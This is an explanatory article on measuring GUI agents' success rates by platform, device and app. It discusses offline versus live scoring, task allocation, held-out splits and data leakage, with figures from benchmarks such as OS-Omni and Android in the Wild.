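# Measuring the robustness of AI agents across platforms, devices and applications

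## What a split test suite measures

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a graphical user interface and clicking, typing or swiping in it. It usually receives an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot, returns an action, receives the next screenshot, and repeats this until it declares the task done or runs out of steps. *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) lists websites, mobile applications and desktop operating systems as the places where such agents now work. Developers test the agents on collections of tasks, and the headline result is usually a single success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes.

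In a split test suite, every task is labelled with its platform (desktop, mobile or web), device, operating system and application, so evaluators can calculate a success rate for each group of tasks that share a label. These rates can differ widely. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 300 tasks in *OS-Omni*, which counts Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web as six platforms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved two thirds of the tasks overall, but 85.4% on Linux and 41.7% on iOS. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 95.8% on Linux and 18.8% on iOS. Human testers solved between 72.6% and 79.8% of the tasks on each platform.

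### Recorded demonstrations and live environments

Evaluators score GUI agents in one of two ways. The cheaper way, called offline evaluation, uses a recorded demonstration. A person carries out the task once while software saves every screenshot and action. At each step of the recording, the agent sees the saved screen and proposes an action, and a program compares that action with the person's. The next screen comes from the recording whatever action the agent proposes.

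The comparison needs exact rules. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), a click counts as correct if it lands inside the target element's box, typed text if it matches the recorded text, and a scroll if it goes in the recorded direction. Evaluators can report the share of correct steps, the share of tasks with every step correct, or both. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) reports both.

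Most tasks have more than one right answer. Google Calendar's help page *Create an event* lists several ways to begin on a computer: click an empty slot in the grid, press the Create button, or use the shortcut Shift + C. If the person in the recording pressed the button, an agent that clicks the slot gets no credit, even though that also works. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this partial verifiability in *GUI-Libra*, and argue that it makes step scores weak predictors of live success during reinforcement learning.

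Recording several valid actions or routes reduces the problem. For *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, annotators recorded several valid routes through each task and merged them into a graph, so an agent succeeds by following any recorded path to the end. *OpenCUA* (2025) includes an offline test of 61 Windows and 39 macOS tasks with several accepted actions at a step, and its step score rises with live success. This result is largely consistent with the warning from Yang and colleagues, which concerns tests with a single accepted action and models rewarded in training for matching it.

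A live environment avoids the comparison altogether. The agent operates real software in a virtual machine, emulator or simulator, and when it stops, a checking program inspects what it left behind. Shen and colleagues write the rule as

$$R(\tau) = g(s_T)$$

where τ is the whole run of screens and actions, $s_T$ is the state of the system at the end, and g is the checking program. The route plays no part in the score. For a calendar task on iOS, g opens the calendar app's database and looks for the events that should be there, and for any that should not, with their titles, times, locations and notes.

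Final-state scoring gives an agent no credit for a nearly correct result. *MobileRL* (2025) describes three agents attempting a task from *AndroidWorld* (2024), an older live Android benchmark that builds instructions from templates with blanks for the date, hour and title. The agents had to create a weekly event starting at 14:00 and lasting 60 minutes. All three got the title and basic settings right, but one set the end time to 16:00 instead of 15:00, and another skipped an adjustment and saved the wrong duration. Step scoring would have given both agents credit for most of their work, but a check of the saved event gives them none.

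Live scores can be higher than offline scores. *UItron* (2025) describes models that did better on live Chinese phone apps than on offline tasks, where any failed step fails the whole task. An agent that has an independent 95% chance of matching the recording at each step will complete ten steps without a miss only about 60% of the time. In a live test, it could press the wrong button, notice, and go back. A suite that scores its desktop tasks from recordings and its phone tasks live would therefore show a gap between platforms even for an agent that is equally good on both.

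### One appointment on four screens

Suppose the instruction is to add a dentist's appointment on Thursday from three to four. On a Mac, according to Apple's *Add, modify, or delete events in Calendar on Mac*, the user can drag from the start time to the end time in the week view and fill in a small window, or type the appointment as a phrase from which the app sets the date. In Google's web calendar, the user clicks a slot in the grid, adds a title and clicks Save. The grid looks similar, but it is inside a browser, with tabs and an address bar around it.

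On a phone, the user does the task by filling in a form. In Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the user enters the start and end times, swipes up if necessary to reach the remaining fields, and taps Add. Shen and colleagues identify the parts that trouble agents: picker wheels, which the user spins to set an hour; modal sheets, which block the rest of the app until the user closes them; and an on-screen keyboard, which can cover the field the agent needs. A tablet also uses touch instead of a mouse, but its screen has room for a layout closer to the desktop's.

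The available actions also differ by platform. In OS-Omni, the desktop list includes right-clicks and keyboard shortcuts, the mobile lists include a long press, and only the iOS list has an action for accepting or dismissing a system alert. The agent must also format its answers differently, using Python commands for the mouse and keyboard on a desktop, commands for a debugging tool on Android, and structured data objects on iOS.

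Screen resolution also differs between platforms. Shen and colleagues capture desktop screens at 1920 × 1080 pixels and phone screens at whatever resolution the device has. This affects scoring when an agent's clicks are compared with recorded ones. ElderBench accepts a click within 50 pixels of the recorded one, which is 4.6% of the width of a 1080-pixel-wide phone screen. On a 1920-pixel-wide desktop screen the same rule would allow only 2.6%, so a desktop agent would have to click more precisely for the same credit.

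The "phone" and "desktop" tests differ in several ways at once. A gap between the two rates shows that one or more of these differences affects the agent's performance, but not which.

### The total as a weighted sum

Let $s_g$ be the agent's success rate in group g, and $w_g$ that group's share of the tasks, so that the shares add up to one. Overall success is then

$$S = \sum_g w_g \, s_g$$

In a finished test suite, a group's weight is its share of the tasks, so a group with 48 of 300 tasks has a weight of 0.16. In use, its weight is its share of the tasks people give the agent, which need not match its share of the suite.

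When the total moves from S to S′, the change has two parts:

$$S' - S = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\, s_g + \sum_g w'_g\, (s'_g - s_g)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of changing the mix of tasks while the agent's performance in each group stays the same, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the agent getting better or worse within groups.

Claude Opus 5.5's results on Linux and iOS show how a change in the mix of tasks can be mistaken for a drop in the agent's performance. The model would score 63.6% in a suite with equal numbers of Linux and iOS tasks, but 50.4% if four fifths of the tasks were iOS tasks. The total would also fall to about 50.4% if the numbers stayed equal but an iOS update broke something and cut the iOS rate from 41.7% to 15.5%. Readers need the rate for each group to tell these two cases apart. With those rates, they can also recompute the total for any other mix of the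 same groups without running the agent again.

### Absent groups and groups in other proportions

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in an agent's training or tuning and the mix it meets in tests or in use. The standard vocabulary comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from areas such as medicine, satellite imaging and wildlife monitoring. They call the groups domains and write both the training data and the test data as mixtures of them:

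$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

$P_d$ is the distribution of examples within domain d, and the q's are the mixing weights. The training weights affect how good the model becomes in each domain, while the test weights affect only how those results are combined.

In domain generalization, no test domain appears in the training data. One WILDS dataset has tumour images from several hospitals for training and images from another hospital for testing. A GUI equivalent would be tuning an agent on Windows, Android and web tasks and testing it on iOS. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but in different proportions. For example, the tuning data might have nine Windows tasks for every macOS task, while the test has equal numbers of each.

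Koh and colleagues usually score domain generalization by average error and subpopulation shift by the worst domain. The choice depends on what the groups represent. Held-out hospitals or phones are normally a sample. An evaluator who tests an agent on five held-out phones mainly wants to know how it will do on the next phone it meets, and the average over the five is a reasonable estimate of that. The lowest of the five scores would depend heavily on which phones were in the sample, and would tend to fall as evaluators added more.

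With subpopulation shift, the groups are known in advance and people in every group need the system to work. An average can hide poor performance on a small group. On a WILDS dataset of online comments, a standard model for detecting toxic comments was right 92.2% of the time on average and 56.0% of the time for the worst demographic group. The weighted sum also cannot fall below the worst-group score, the lowest $s_g$, whatever mix of those groups turns up later, because the weights are never negative and add up to one.

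The pairing of setting and metric is usual but not required. For product reviews by people absent from the training data, Koh and colleagues score the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, because they want consistent results for individuals. The boundary between the settings is also not always clear. If an agent's tuning data contains a dozen iOS tasks among a hundred thousand others, iOS formally counts as a known group even though it is practically new to the agent.

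### Level differences and losses under shift

Group results can measure two different things, which people often confuse. A level difference, $s_g - s_h$, is the difference in success between two groups under the same conditions. A loss under shift is the drop in success within one group when conditions change, for example when the group is removed from the tuning data, an app gets a new version, or the screen gets smaller.

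In a hypothetical example, developers tune an agent five times, first with data from all four groups and then four more times, each time leaving out a different group's data.

| Group | Success with the group in the tuning data | Success with the group left out | Loss under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Web | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Tablet | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
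| Phone | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The level difference between desktop and phone is 40 points, and the loss under shift is zero everywhere. The agent does equally badly on phones with or without phone data, so its low phone score is not a failure to generalize. Perhaps the phone tasks are harder, or the agent cannot work picker wheels however many it has practised on. More tuning data of the same kind would not help. An agent with the reverse profile might score 60% in every group when tuned on all of them, but drop to 35% in whichever group its developers left out. An ordinary split report would show equal scores across groups and miss that drop.

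The invented pattern also occurs in real data. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, under a policy that the researchers oppose as racially discriminatory. They trained a model to predict who had a weapon. At a threshold that caught 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians whom the model flagged were carrying one, compared with 36.2% of the White pedestrians. To test whether a lack of data explained the gap, the researchers trained the model on the same number of examples, all of Black pedestrians. The figure for Black pedestrians was then 13.1%. They concluded that the records were probably noisier for some groups, possibly because of the policing itself.

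Their satellite images gave the opposite result. They trained a model to recognize land use in images taken before a certain year, then tested it on later ones. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% on the same kind of test when the training set also included later images. The difference between regions appeared only when the test moved to later years. So the two quantities are distinct but not independent, and an evaluator who measures level differences only under familiar conditions may miss the ones that matter.

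OS-Omni's results by platform are level differences. Gemini 4 Argon's 77-point gap between Linux and iOS does not measure a loss, because conditions do not change within either group. Calling the gap a failure on an unfamiliar platform would require knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders do not know for commercial models. Public weights do not reveal the training data either. Of the twelve training recipes for GUI models that Yang and colleagues compare, nine come with open data; UI-TARS and GLM-4.1-V have public weights but no public data, and Ferret-UI Lite has neither. Even open data may cover only the tuning stage. GUI-Libra's own agents, for example, start from existing base models, whose earlier training could have included screenshots of any popular app.

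Shen and colleagues expect tasks from a fixed suite to leak into training data, and plan to release sets of 300 new tasks. Even with new tasks, a model may already have seen iOS in training. A commercial model's low iOS score is good evidence that it is worse at those iOS tasks than at the Linux ones, but doesn't show whether iOS was absent, rare or plentiful in its training data.

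## Choosing the groups and allocating the tasks

Evaluators have to choose the groups before they write the tasks, because they can calculate a rate for a group only if the suite has enough tasks with that label. They pick the axes, define the labels on each axis, decide how to handle labels that exist only inside other labels, and divide the tasks among the groups. They also fix the test harness, the software that shows the agent its screens, carries out its actions and scores the result.

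### Picking the axes

An axis is a property by which a suite splits its tasks, such as operating system or type of app. The right axes depend on what the evaluators want to find out. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is about systems that work better for some groups of people than for others. It distinguishes exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which are meant to give conclusive evidence. An exploratory suite can have many axes and little data in each group. A confirmatory suite needs roughly balanced groups with plenty of data in each, which in practice means a few groups on one or two axes.

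The usual starting point is to group tasks by platform, as the survey *OS Agents* (2025) does with benchmarks. Using only desktop, mobile and web leaves more tasks for each group, but hides any difference between Windows and macOS or between Android and iOS. Splitting by operating system makes more sense if users cannot easily switch systems or if developers will fix problems one system at a time.

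Other axes describe the device or the task. *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations* (2024) varies icon positions, font size, wallpaper, language and device type across 131 Android tasks. *UINavBench*, by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues at Apple, labels iPhone tasks by what they demand of the agent, including planning, perception and memory. Labels like these may help more in explaining why an agent fails, but they are harder to assign than a platform label such as iOS, because people may disagree about whether a task requires, for example, common-sense knowledge.

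Tasks will also differ in properties that the evaluators did not choose as axes. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such a property: leave it in the proportions found in real use, hold it constant, or vary it over the same range in every group. For example, if every task uses the default font size, font size cannot explain a gap between platforms, but the suite will not reveal whether an agent fails on phones with large text. Varying the size on every platform would reveal this but would require more tasks.

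Evaluators can record the app version, language and screen resolution of every task even if they allocate tasks only by operating system, because recording a label takes much less work than writing tasks for it. They will want those labels when they look for the cause of a performance gap.

### Defining each label

The weighted sum for overall success works only if the groups' shares add up to one, so each task needs exactly one label per axis. Tasks that use several apps make this difficult. UINavBench has 116 tasks, but because of such tasks, the counts for its nine app categories add up to 145. Those counts fairly describe coverage, but they can't be used as weights.

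Shen and colleagues avoid the problem in OS-Omni by putting every task that crosses applications in the cross-application category, whatever the apps are. Of the 300 tasks, 138 are daily-life, 59 professional, 53 cross-application and 50 web. However, under this rule a task combining email and a calendar does not count as evidence about either kind of app. A separate list of every app used in each task would preserve that information.

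A "web success rate" needs a definition of "web", since more than one is reasonable. OS-Omni has 48 tasks on its web platform but 50 in its web category, because two iOS tasks consist of browsing in Safari.

Some tasks fit none of the platform labels. In OS-Omni's cross-device workflows, a Windows or Ubuntu desktop shows an Android phone in a window. The agent operates both with a mouse and keyboard, so it uses Android apps without any touch actions. Shen and colleagues put these workflows in a separate group.

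### Nested labels and empty cells

Two axes are crossed when every label on one can occur with every label on the other. They are nested when each label on one axis exists only within certain labels on the other. Operating system versions are nested within operating systems, since iOS 18 exists only within iOS, and many apps are too. For plain text and notes, OS-Omni uses Notepad on Windows, TextEdit on macOS, Markor on Android and FSNotes on iOS. Splitting results by app name would leave TextEdit with no counterpart on the other systems. Grouping all four as text editors allows a comparison, but any difference between Windows and macOS in that group could come from the operating systems, the apps or both.

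This is normal for suites built from existing software. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers the same six platforms as OS-Omni. The supplement to a later version lists the apps used, and no app is on the lists for all three desktop systems. OneNote is on the Windows and Linux lists, and Zotero is on the Linux and macOS lists.

Web tasks always run in a browser on some operating system. OS-Omni's framework supports Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari, but all web tasks in the first release run in Chrome or Chromium on the same kind of Ubuntu virtual machine as the Linux tasks. The web rate therefore measures performance in Chrome or Chromium on Ubuntu, and an agent might do better or worse in Safari on a Mac. Separate labels for the web interface, browser and host system would make this clear.

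Even when all combinations exist, crossing axes quickly uses up the tasks. The table starts with 300 tasks, divided as evenly as possible.

| Axes | Cells | Tasks per cell | Effect of one task on the cell's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six operating systems or platforms | 6 | 50 | 2 points |
| … and five app types | 30 | 10 | 10 points |
| … and two screen sizes | 60 | 5 | 20 points |
| … and two languages | 120 | 2.5 | 40 points |

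Keeping 50 tasks in each of the 30 cells would take 1,500 tasks. In practice, the number of tasks per cell also varies. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 apps for OS-Omni and report how many tasks use each app on each platform. Of the 108 combinations of app and platform, 58 have no tasks and none has more than six.

Evaluators can still cross two axes without reporting every cell. If each of six platforms has ten tasks from each of five app types, the cells are too small to compare one by one, but every platform has the same mix of app types. A difference between two platforms' rates then cannot come from one platform having more spreadsheet tasks. If a combination matters, such as banking apps on phones, evaluators can choose it in advance and write extra tasks for it. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting some combined groups, because poor results in a combination may not show up in the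 rates for each axis. Their example is a study in which commercial gender classifiers made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall.

### Equal allocation and allocation by usage

Evaluators can give each group the same number of tasks, or give more tasks to the groups that people use most. The choice follows from which number they want to estimate precisely. The variance of a group's measured success rate, a measure of its random error, shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks in the group, $n_g$. With a budget of B tasks, the problem is to choose the $n_g$ that minimise

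$$\sum_g \frac{a_g}{n_g} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_g n_g = B$$

where $a_g$ expresses how much error in group g matters. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) solves this by setting the derivative for each group to the same value, so that moving a task from one group to another no longer helps. The result is

$$n_g = B\,\frac{\sqrt{a_g}}{\sum_h \sqrt{a_h}}$$

If error in every group matters equally, all the $a_g$ are the same and every group gets the same number of tasks. If the aim is a precise usage-weighted average, $a_g = w_g^2$, where $w_g$ is the usage weight of group g, and the number of tasks in each group should be proportional to its usage. If the evaluators also know how much results vary within each group, they can set $a_g = w_g^2\sigma_g^2$, where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the results in group g. This is called Neyman allocation, and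 it moves tasks towards groups with mixed results and away from groups where the agent nearly always passes or fails.

Neyman allocation is risky because evaluators must first estimate each group's standard deviation. According to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), wrong estimates can make the result less precise than a simple random sample. Neyman allocation is also a poor fit for a public benchmark because the standard deviations depend on the agent, so an allocation tuned to a strong agent would be wrong for a weak one.

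Allocating tasks by usage can leave too few on less common platforms. Shen and colleagues cite StatCounter's figures for March 2026, which give Windows 60.8% of worldwide desktop traffic, macOS 14.76% and Linux 3.16%. OS-Omni has 144 tasks on these three systems, 48 on each. Allocating them in proportion to traffic would give 111 to Windows, 27 to macOS and 6 to Linux. If results vary equally within each system, the standard error of the Linux success rate would be 2.8 times as large with 6 tasks as with 48. Equal allocation makes the traffic-weighted average less precise, but its standard error would be only about 1.4 times as large as under allocation by traffic. Equal allocation is therefore better for a suite meant to compare platforms, since six tasks are too few for a reliable Linux rate and evaluators can still apply usage weights afterwards.

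Web traffic is also only a rough guide to how people will use agents. Someone who browses on a phone may still run most of their agent tasks on a desktop.

Allocating tasks by usage makes more sense when there are too many groups to cover evenly. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 94 widely used commercial Android apps with 350 tasks, an average of fewer than four per app. It gives more tasks to apps with higher daily use and tests only the essential functions of the rest. CapCut, a video editor, has 31 tasks, and rednote, Douyin and Meitu have 30 each. The results can support conclusions about everyday phone use, and perhaps about those four apps, but not a ranking of all 94.

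### OS-Omni: equal numbers on six platforms

The first release of OS-Omni, v1 (November 2026), has 300 tasks. Each of its six platforms has 48, and the remaining 12 are cross-device workflows, six with an Ubuntu desktop and six with Windows. Thirty computer science graduate students spent about 2,400 hours writing the tasks and 400 hours checking them, which is more than nine hours per task.

An annotator who knew the software wrote each instruction, starting state and checking program, and a second annotator looked for ambiguities. The annotators compared how many steps a person should need on each platform and revised tasks to reduce large differences. Finally, they confirmed that the checking program accepted a known correct solution and rejected failed attempts.

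The platforms still differed after calibration. People needed an average of 45.6 steps per task on Android and 89.4 on macOS. Yet macOS was the fastest of the five operating systems, at 165 seconds per task, compared with 207 to 213 seconds on the others. Steps and time therefore rank the platforms differently, and neither fully measures difficulty. Using the same number of tasks on each platform ensures similar precision, but whether those tasks are comparably difficult has to be checked separately.

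Tasks in real shopping, banking or travel services need accounts and payments, and the services change without warning. Shen and colleagues therefore built 18 apps as replacements. The apps have fixed data, and some also have a fixed current date, so that an instruction about "tomorrow" always refers to the same day. Nine imitate consumer services and have versions for several platforms with the same underlying data. The other nine run only in the browser and cover work such as document editing, 3D modelling and network analysis.

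These apps appear in 180 of the 300 tasks, but are unevenly spread across platforms: all 48 web tasks, 43 on Android, 33 on Windows, 27 each on macOS and iOS, and only 2 on Linux. Comparing Linux with the web therefore also means comparing mostly existing desktop software with apps written for the benchmark. The shopping app, OpenShop, is the only one with tasks on all six platforms. Its tasks come closest to a fully crossed design, but there are only 23 of them, far too few to compare the platforms on their own.

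Shen and colleagues intend every new release to be harder than the last, so results need a version number. If an agent's success rate on iOS falls between v1 and v2, the harder tasks may be the reason.

*RecreationWorld* (2026) includes a benchmark that also divides its tasks equally, but among fewer platforms. It has 50 tasks each on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web, and in each task an agent explores a working copy of an app and then rebuilds it. The first four platforms share one list of nine app categories, while the web tasks use a separate list of ten, so readers cannot directly compare the mix of web tasks with the mix on the other platforms.

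### MMBench-GUI: balanced in total, uneven in live tasks

MMBench-GUI is much larger, with 8,123 items at four levels. The first level has 3,582 multiple-choice questions about screenshots, and the second has 3,574 items in which the agent must locate an element on the screen. Only the third and fourth levels have live tasks, with 719 within one app and 248 across several. The total looks fairly balanced, and Wang and colleagues point out that no platform has more than 22% of it, but the live tasks are less evenly divided among platforms.

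| Platform | OS-Omni v1 | MMBench-GUI, all items | MMBench-GUI, live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 48 | 1,536 | 180 |
| macOS | 48 | 1,013 | 70 |
| Linux | 48 | 1,344 | 369 |
| iOS | 48 | 989 | 0 |
| Android | 48 | 1,758 | 146 |
| Web | 48 | 1,483 | 202 |
| Cross-device | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 8,123 | 967 |

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers six platforms for reading screens but only five for completing tasks, because Apple's restrictions kept them from including live tasks on iOS. Linux has more than five times as many live tasks as macOS.

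Much of this imbalance comes from the sources of the tasks. Wang and colleagues took most live tasks from existing suites for single platforms, including OSWorld for Linux and AndroidWorld for Android. MMBench-GUI has 369 Linux tasks and 116 single-app Android tasks, the same numbers as OSWorld and AndroidWorld. Reusing tested tasks saves much work, but it also carries over the old suites' sizes, apps and standards of difficulty. Wang and colleagues found no live suite to reuse for macOS, so they wrote 70 new tasks.

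Evaluators should publish the full table of task counts, because a written description alone can mislead readers about a benchmark's composition. Wang and colleagues write that they left mobile tasks out of the single-app level, but their table lists 116 Android tasks at that level.

### Fixing the test harness

A harness can give agents different information or opportunities on different platforms. Evaluators should make these conditions as equal as they can and report any remaining differences.

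**Observations.** OS-Omni's main results use screenshots only. The harness can also supply the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. Shen and colleagues leave it out because its coverage and accuracy vary by platform and app, so agents would not have equal information even if they all received the tree. The results may therefore understate the performance of agents that use the tree in practice. Some differences in what agents can observe are unavoidable. In RecreationWorld, for example, agents can inspect a website's code because the server has to send it to the browser, but they cannot see the source code of desktop and Android apps.

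OS-Omni's platforms share a core set of actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, which the harness translates into native commands. A click becomes a mouse event on Linux and a call to Apple's testing framework on iOS. A missing action can make tasks impossible. Wang and colleagues attribute many failures on web tasks to models being unable to switch browser tabs. Instructions also matter, and OS-Omni's differ by platform. Its Windows prompt forbids opening a terminal, while its Linux and macOS prompts tell the agent to work through the visible desktop but don't explicitly ban terminals.

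In some evaluations, the agent combines two models. In *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), closed models such as GPT-5.1 plan the actions, and another model, UI-Venus-72B, carries them out on the screen. The results apply to the pair, so evaluators should use the same pair on every platform.

**Step and time limits.** Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 50 steps for several agents. Success rose by 5.7 points for GPT-4o combined with a model for locating elements, but by only 0.4 points for Aguvis-72B, so the limit can change the gap between agents. The same limit may also allow more actions on one platform than on another. OS-Omni allows 300 steps of up to 180 seconds each on every platform, but its desktop and Android prompts let the agent send several commands in one step, while the iOS prompt calls for a single action. Filling in a form with six fields could therefore take one step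 on Windows and six or more on an iPhone.

Each run should start from the same state. OS-Omni restores or copies a clean virtual machine or simulator on most platforms, and resets the apps and device settings on Android. Resetting is harder with real online services. Agrawal and colleagues use physical iPhones, and resetting the phone does not remove a note from a cloud account or unfollow a podcast, so they run scripts after each task to undo such changes. They also exclude tasks that need payments.

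**The success checker.** Programs can inspect files and databases in OS-Omni, but commercial apps usually hide that information. Sui and colleagues therefore have a model judge the agent's screenshots against written criteria, and its verdicts agree with human judgements 87.37% of the time. A benchmark of the most-used apps will often have to use a less reliable checker. If only one platform in a suite uses such a checker, its errors will affect the measured gap between platforms.

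Runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crashed simulator or a model service that stops responding. Shen and colleagues recommend counting these runs separately and publishing the rate of invalid runs for each platform, along with the number of tasks, the timeout rate, the average number of steps in successful runs, and the observation and action settings. Before testing any agents, Wang and colleagues checked for such problems by running all 967 candidate live tasks with a reference agent or a script. They removed about 18 tasks that kept failing for outside reasons and repaired about 13 more.

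## Testing on devices, versions and apps kept out of training

To measure a loss under shift, and not just a level difference, evaluators need to know which devices, versions or apps the agent was trained on. The surest way to know is to tune an agent themselves. To make a held-out split, they choose a label, such as one phone or one version of Android, and put every task with that label in the test set. For comparison, they usually tune the agent again on a random split, in which every label can appear in both the training set and the test set.

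In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) split 715,142 recordings of people using Android to test agents on an unseen Android version and on unseen domains, meaning apps and websites. For the version test, they trained on recordings from Android 10, 11 and 12 and tested on Android 13. For the domain test, they randomly assigned 80% of domains to training and 10% each to validation and testing, keeping all of a domain's recordings together.

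How evaluators choose what to hold out affects what the result means. Domains drawn at random are a fair sample, so their average score can forecast the score on another domain of the same sort. Android 13 is a single version, chosen because it was the newest, so its score describes only one upgrade, and the next upgrade could change more or less. The test recordings also differ from the training recordings, whereas a paired test runs the same task before and after a change to the interface.

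### What can leak across a split

A split leaks if the training set contains material that helps with the test tasks but would not help as much with a truly new device or app. Repeated instructions are the simplest case. The largest part of Android in the Wild has 625,542 recordings of only 306 instructions, about 2,000 per instruction on average. Splitting the recordings at random puts practically all of those instructions in both the training and test sets.

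Splitting instructions by exact wording could put "open the shopping cart" in training and "view the shopping cart" in the test. Rawles and colleagues therefore had a language model replace either the verbs or the subjects with blanks. With the subjects blanked, requests to add a speaker to the cart at one shop and a laptop at another share a template, and all recordings with that template go to the same side of the split. In the part of the dataset with 306 instructions, their best agent matched 75.7% of recorded steps on the random split, 63.4% on Android 13 and 48.4% on unseen subject templates, so unfamiliar instructions lowered its score more than an unfamiliar Android version did. In the other four parts, where each instruction has far fewer recordings, the subject-template scores were about as high as the random-split ones.

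The same task can also appear in both training and test apps. In *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility*, Burns, Arsan and colleagues (2022) collected 4,707 demonstrations in 125 Android apps for the MoTIF dataset. They often had people attempt the same typical requests in every app of a category, such as music. An agent tested on an unseen music app may therefore have been trained on the same request in another music app. This is reasonable in a test of new apps, since users also make familiar requests in unfamiliar apps, but the score does not measure performance on new tasks in new apps.

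Extra training data can also expose an agent to the test apps. Burns and colleagues added RicoSCA, a collection of synthetic commands for thousands of app screens, to their agents' training data. Because it could have included the test apps, they changed its training split to exclude the apps meant to be unseen. Evaluators can't do the same for a base model whose earlier training data is secret.

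Finally, developers can leak information by choosing settings on the test set. In *GUI Odyssey*, Lu, Shao and colleagues (2024) gave their agent different numbers of earlier screenshots. On the random split, the agent got 75.25% of steps correct with two screenshots and 74.25% with four, but four worked better on unseen devices, apps and tasks. Developers who want an agent for new devices should therefore not choose settings on a random split. If they choose on the held-out test set, its score becomes too optimistic, because they have picked the setting that happened to suit it. Koh and colleagues avoid both problems in WILDS by using a separate validation set from a third group of domains. In their wildlife data, the training, validation and test photos come from three separate sets of cameras.

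### Held-out designs from 2022 to 2026

MoTIF's test sets had only two kinds of app, seen and unseen. Android in the Wild added splits by Android version and template. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, which has 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps and separate tests for unseen apps, tasks and app categories. GUI Odyssey followed in the same year with splits by device, app and task. In all four datasets, evaluators score agents against recordings.

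*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also holds out apps but runs the agent in working software instead of on recordings. The researchers built simulated versions of 50 Chinese apps from 1,570 recordings of the real ones. The apps fall into ten domains, such as shopping, travel and health. Before generating any training tasks, the researchers set aside one app per domain, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 2,048 tasks in the other 40. They scored the agent by the final state of the app.

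Holding out one app per domain prevents any single kind of app from dominating the test, but it also means that the training set contains apps similar to each held-out one. For example, the agent never trained on Pinduoduo, but it did train on Taobao and JD, which are also shopping apps. AndroidControl's category split is stricter because it excludes every app in the held-out categories from training. The Trace2World test has 176 tasks in unseen apps, or about 18 per app, so the average over the ten apps is more reliable than the result for any one of them. Trace2World also tested its agent on real phones, but only with apps from the training group.

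| Source and dataset | What the score counts | Familiar test set | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, MoTIF | Whole recordings | 32.4% | Apps 28.3% |
| Rawles and colleagues, Android in the Wild | Steps | 73.1% | Android 13 63.2% |
| The same, three parts with domain scores | Steps | 75.4% | Domains 59.7% |
| Li and colleagues, AndroidControl | Steps | 70.8% | Apps 58.5%, tasks 59.6%, categories 57.4% |
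| Lu and colleagues, GUI Odyssey | Steps | 74.25% | Device 68.23%, apps 62.64%, tasks 55.76% |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues, Trace2World | Whole live tasks | 62.4% | Apps 52.8% |

Scores drop in every row, but the sizes of the drops can't be compared because the rows use different agents, tasks and scoring rules. The MoTIF row shows the best of three models. The other two models' scores fell from 22.5% to 17.7% and from 20.7% to 15.1%.

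Android in the Wild has two rows because its published average for the random split covers all five parts of the dataset, while the one for unseen domains covers only three. The drop between the published averages is 13.4 points, but on the three parts that have both scores it is 15.7 points.

These datasets are still used for other purposes, including research on federated training, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

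### Step accuracy and whole-task success in GUI Odyssey

GUI Odyssey has 7,735 recordings from six emulated Android devices, including phones, a tablet and a foldable phone. Every task involves more than one app, and the average recording has 15.4 steps. Lu and colleagues built OdysseyAgent by tuning Qwen-VL, an open model that reads images and text, separately for each split.

| Split | Test set | Step accuracy | Whole-task success |
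|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A quarter of all recordings | 74.25% | 8.83% |
| Device | All 1,262 recordings from the foldable phone | 68.23% | 4.13% |
| App | Recordings that use any of the held-out apps, about 15% of the total | 62.64% | 7.65% |
| Task | Recordings of a tenth of the task types | 55.76% | 0.30% |

By step accuracy, unseen apps are harder for the agent than the unseen device. By whole-task success, the unseen device is harder. Lu and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent matches every recorded step, so longer recordings are harder to complete. With independent steps and a step accuracy of p, the chance of completing n steps is

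$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = p^n$$

At 70% step accuracy, an agent would complete about 2.8% of ten-step tasks. If half the tasks had five steps and half had fifteen, the average length would still be ten, but at the same step accuracy the agent would complete 16.8% of the short tasks and 0.5% of the long ones, or 8.6% overall. Whole-task success therefore depends mostly on how many short tasks a test set contains.

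The effect is also steep in AndroidControl's results. Li and colleagues found that step accuracy hardly changed with task length, but their tuned model completed 21.3% of five-step tasks and only 7.6% of six-step tasks. This drop is larger than the formula predicts, so the six-step tasks may have differed in ways other than length.

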